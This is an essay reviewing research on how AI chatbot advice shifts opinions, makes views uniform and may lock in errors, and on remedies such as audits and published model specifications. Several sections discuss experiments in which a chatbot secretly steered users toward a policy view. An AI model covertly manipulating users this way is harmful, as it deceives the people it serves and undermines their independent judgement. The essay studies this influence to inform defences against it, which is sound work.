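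Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The quiet version had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw the topic mentioned, even after the team added economic news to the home page. When the topic did come up, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Weekly surveys also showed no growth in the effect. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

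This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could gradually change the public's view of one policy by secretly editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about general habits of advice. A habit of discussing costs before rights, for example, could affect most conversations about what to do, rather than 3.4% of them, and it might alter how people reason without changing their answer to any survey question. Participants were also slightly aware of the quiet persuasion and became a little less willing to keep using the chatbot. An unintended habit that competing chatbots share would probably not drive users away.

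There is less evidence about moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people each talked with two chatbots, one that tried to change their moral judgments and one that was neutral. An index of how far their judgments moved in the intended direction was 0.11 higher for the persuasive chatbot immediately afterwards and 0.13 higher two weeks later. This hints that such changes can last, but with so few people, the two-week result was only just statistically significant.

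### Whether different models give the same advice

Small shifts in opinion matter more if they are all in the same direction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity of answers with the cosine formula used in the Wikipedia trial, but applied it to numerical representations of meaning. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Two models from different companies both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

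These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, with answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. Those answers typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity comes from sharing a topic and a format.

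Some similarity remains after this correction. The answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But neither team asked people to do the same task, and many people might also choose a river. Similarly, Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that when questions have right answers, two models that both get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other.

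Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, studied advice more directly. They took 3,000 dilemmas from people seeking advice on Reddit and wrote possible actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or independence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

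That contrast is partly an artefact of how many questions each group answered. Most of the models answered 15,000, but each person answered only about 110, so chance alone would make the people's profiles differ. Two models with the same profile may also choose differently in particular dilemmas. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average of the 47 US-born people. The greater risk may therefore be that models give people with unusual priorities an average person's advice, rather than that they push everyone towards strange values. Over time, this could remove minority views that might have turned out to be right.

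Models also make similar mistakes about facts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at r, together they are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4.

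Spiro's figure probably exaggerates how much the models share. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Still, someone who finds that three chatbots agree should be less reassured than if three strangers had agreed.

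### Whether use narrows what people write and study

A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, cited in the LessWrong post about consultants, suggests that similar advice can make people's own work less varied, even though they could ignore it or use it in different ways. Writers who received ideas from an AI model produced stories that readers found more creative, but the stories resembled one another more, so the group as a whole explored less.

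*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than comparable samples that didn't. Papers that built on the AI-assisted work also engaged 22% less with one another.

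This study provides little evidence about advice. Most of the AI in it was older software for tasks such as classifying images. That software needs plenty of data, which seems to be why scientists gathered around topics that have it. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so those papers could cover less ground than the others without narrowing science as a whole. Science would narrow if the rewards drew people away from subjects with little data, which is plausible given the difference in citations.

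Spiro tested whether chatbots directly influenced people's forecasts, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards both what AI models would have predicted and what actually happened. After allowing for the movement towards actual outcomes, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. However, if the true effect were as large as the study's estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. These forecasters were also better than the models at forecasting, so they had little reason to follow them.

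Spiro also found that the pattern of human errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' pattern before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87). This is weak evidence because it covers only five areas, but it fits the idea that the shared errors come from models learning existing human biases. If so, widespread AI advice might preserve old mistakes more than it introduces new ones.

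AI systems now do some research themselves, and their tendencies could narrow it further. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that models can produce new ideas on a well-defined problem, but on more open-ended questions they might mostly reuse existing ones. If models also favoured their own output over better human work, the narrowing could spread wherever people use them to judge and select text, including training data for other models.

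### Whether the loop closes

A tilt could outlast the model that introduced it if people adopt the views it favors and developers train the next model on what those people write. Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues study this feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real AI use.

In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate a quantity, and everyone keeps making new measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's summary a weight λ₂. People treat the summary as independent evidence although it already contains their own views. They therefore count those views twice and become more confident, the AI learns this extra confidence, and the cycle repeats. With N participants including the AI, everyone eventually finds the truth if

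(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough.

Early accidents become permanent above the threshold because new evidence accumulates steadily while the influence of old evidence compounds. The model's equations imply that if the left-hand side is 1.21, measurements from one round eventually count 1.21 times as much as those from two rounds later, and about 14,000 times as much as those from a hundred rounds later. New evidence therefore soon has almost no effect, even though it keeps arriving.

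Having millions of users makes the threshold easy to cross only if the AI gives each person a fixed weight, however many users there are. If the weights of all users together add up to one, the left-hand side is λ₂, and the loop runs away only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users and its own measurements.

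In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. On every topic, the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language, but the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Copies of the same model are also more likely to agree with each other than a hundred people are.

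The real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages were. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. But when they followed the most active users individually, the decline on that measure was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

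Even a clear bend would show only that the new version changed what people wrote, perhaps because they used it for different tasks or responded to its different style. To show that the loop had closed, researchers would need to trace an idea from a model's answers into people's writing, then into the next model's training data, and back to people who had never encountered the idea. This is the least tested step. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users, but a trial of the whole loop would also require a developer to train two versions of a model.

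Ideas can also pass from one AI system to another without any person adopting them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how one AI system might report a news item that other systems then read and repeat. A person who checked several of these systems could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

### Advice that corrects mistakes

The same persuasive power can help people abandon an early error. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. That effect is larger than the one from their own openly persuasive conversation, even though people are supposed to be especially hard to persuade about conspiracy theories.

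AI conversations may also improve how people handle disagreement. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was just as large two weeks later. If it lasted longer, it could matter more than correcting any single belief, because it would change how people respond to later evidence.

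Other experiments have tried to reduce hostility between parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that defied their expectations by voicing disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 partisans practised arguing either for or against their own view, and the effect on their attitudes to the other party depended on how the researchers had designed the dialogue. So a chatbot's makers can influence whether political conversations with it reduce hostility, even if they haven't considered it.

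Whether advice corrects mistakes or spreads them depends heavily on its accuracy, which users are bad at judging. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to the share of its claims that were false. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Users can't reliably filter out a model's errors, so much of the responsibility for preventing them falls on developers.

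### Superintelligent advisers

Future AI advisers might be far more accurate, which might lead their users to agree more. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this hope seriously in their essay for Forethought. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Others reason badly from principles they share and would admit the mistake if somebody pointed it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared even the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. A superintelligent AI, one far better at thinking than any human, might settle questions that human philosophers have not. It could also simulate what someone would believe after millions of years of reflection, from many different starting points.

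Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless doubt that such advice would lead most people to the same values. People could pick advisers with different training and personalities, as politicians pick advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Some might accept only reflection that leaves a religious or environmental commitment untouched. Others might not care about the result, just as someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would think the money should be spent differently, and buy the present anyway. Even a sound argument might not persuade people in the time available, a problem Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

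Better advice would probably bring people much closer to agreement on questions that depend mostly on facts, and leave them divided on ethical questions that facts and reasoning don't settle. But if people choose advisers who share their early beliefs, and the advisers then defend those beliefs, the influence of an accident of upbringing could last much longer than it otherwise would.

If everyone used the same AI adviser, they would avoid disagreements caused by using different ones, but they would all share its bias. Suppose the evidence points to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each time people update their view, they give 1% weight to their adviser, 9% to the evidence and the rest to their current view. If everyone's adviser always recommends 100, they all settle at 55. If half of them instead use an adviser that always recommends 0, the two groups settle at 55 and 45, so the average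 is correct but the groups never agree. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback between people and AI is already making ideas more uniform and may later divide people into separate camps. Models' values are currently so similar that switching advisers probably makes little difference, but this could change if companies start selling advisers with distinct outlooks.

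### Whether any advice is neutral

Developers can't remove every tilt from the advice their systems give, and Ji (2026) explains why in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. People often ask for advice before they know what they want. A student who asks which career to choose may still be forming the goals by which to judge the answer, and a system that ranks careers makes some futures look realistic and leaves others out. For Ji, the options people face are never neutral. Even a plain list has to begin with something, and a refusal to advise leaves the person with whatever influences they already had.

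Ji is right that no advice is neutral, but some tilts are worse than others. Advice that changes when the evidence changes does less lasting harm than advice that doesn't. A tilt that affects everyone in the same direction is also more dangerous than one that varies from person to person. Given the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, a chatbot that always presented moral cases in one order would probably shift all its users together. Its developer could randomize the order for each user without knowing which order was neutral. Each person would still be affected, but the shifts would nearly cancel across a million users.

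### Remedies and the links they act on

Most proposed remedies act on only one link in the chain.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Varied advisers | How similar the advice is | Models from different companies make many of the same errors |
| Published specifications and outside audits | What developers train models to do | A tilt that nobody intended may go unnoticed |
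| The strongest opposing case | How far one conversation moves someone | Somebody has to decide which case is strongest |
| Independent evidence | How far opinion settles from the evidence | Some moral questions have little evidence bearing on them |
| Reversible decisions | What a temporary tilt can permanently change | Some decisions can't be undone |

Adding more companies won't help much if they all train similar models, as the forecasting results suggest. Getting more varied answers from existing models may be easier. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers, and changing a prompt takes almost no effort. But someone who wants one good answer has no reason to ask for five, so developers would probably have to build the variety in.

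Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, and the two best-known ones address influence. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models never to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including through selective emphasis or omission.

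Such documents give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, though they don't guarantee that a model will meet it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. Such audits would probably have caught their own experimental chatbot. They would be less likely to catch a tilt present from the beginning in every company's models, because nothing would change and no model would stand out.

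Showing people the strongest opposing case could reduce the effect of a single conversation, but the persuasion experiments suggest that it matters how the case is presented. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, a chatbot that gives twenty facts for one side and one sentence for the other would do little to reduce that effect.

Independent evidence is the most general remedy, because it works even against a tilt that nobody has identified. In the common-source model, raising the weight on evidence from 9% to 19% reduces the source's lasting effect from 10% of the distance to 5%. Developers can also give less weight to beliefs that users may have picked up from earlier models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, bringing the weights back below the threshold before the group becomes overconfident is enough to let it find the truth.

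Finally, delaying a decision helps against a single persuasive campaign. If the campaign's effect fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about a seventh of it would remain at a vote held ten months later. But delay doesn't help against a tilt that recurs in every day's conversations, because the tilt will be just as strong when the vote takes place. In that case, people need to be able to reopen the decision after someone finds and corrects the tilt.
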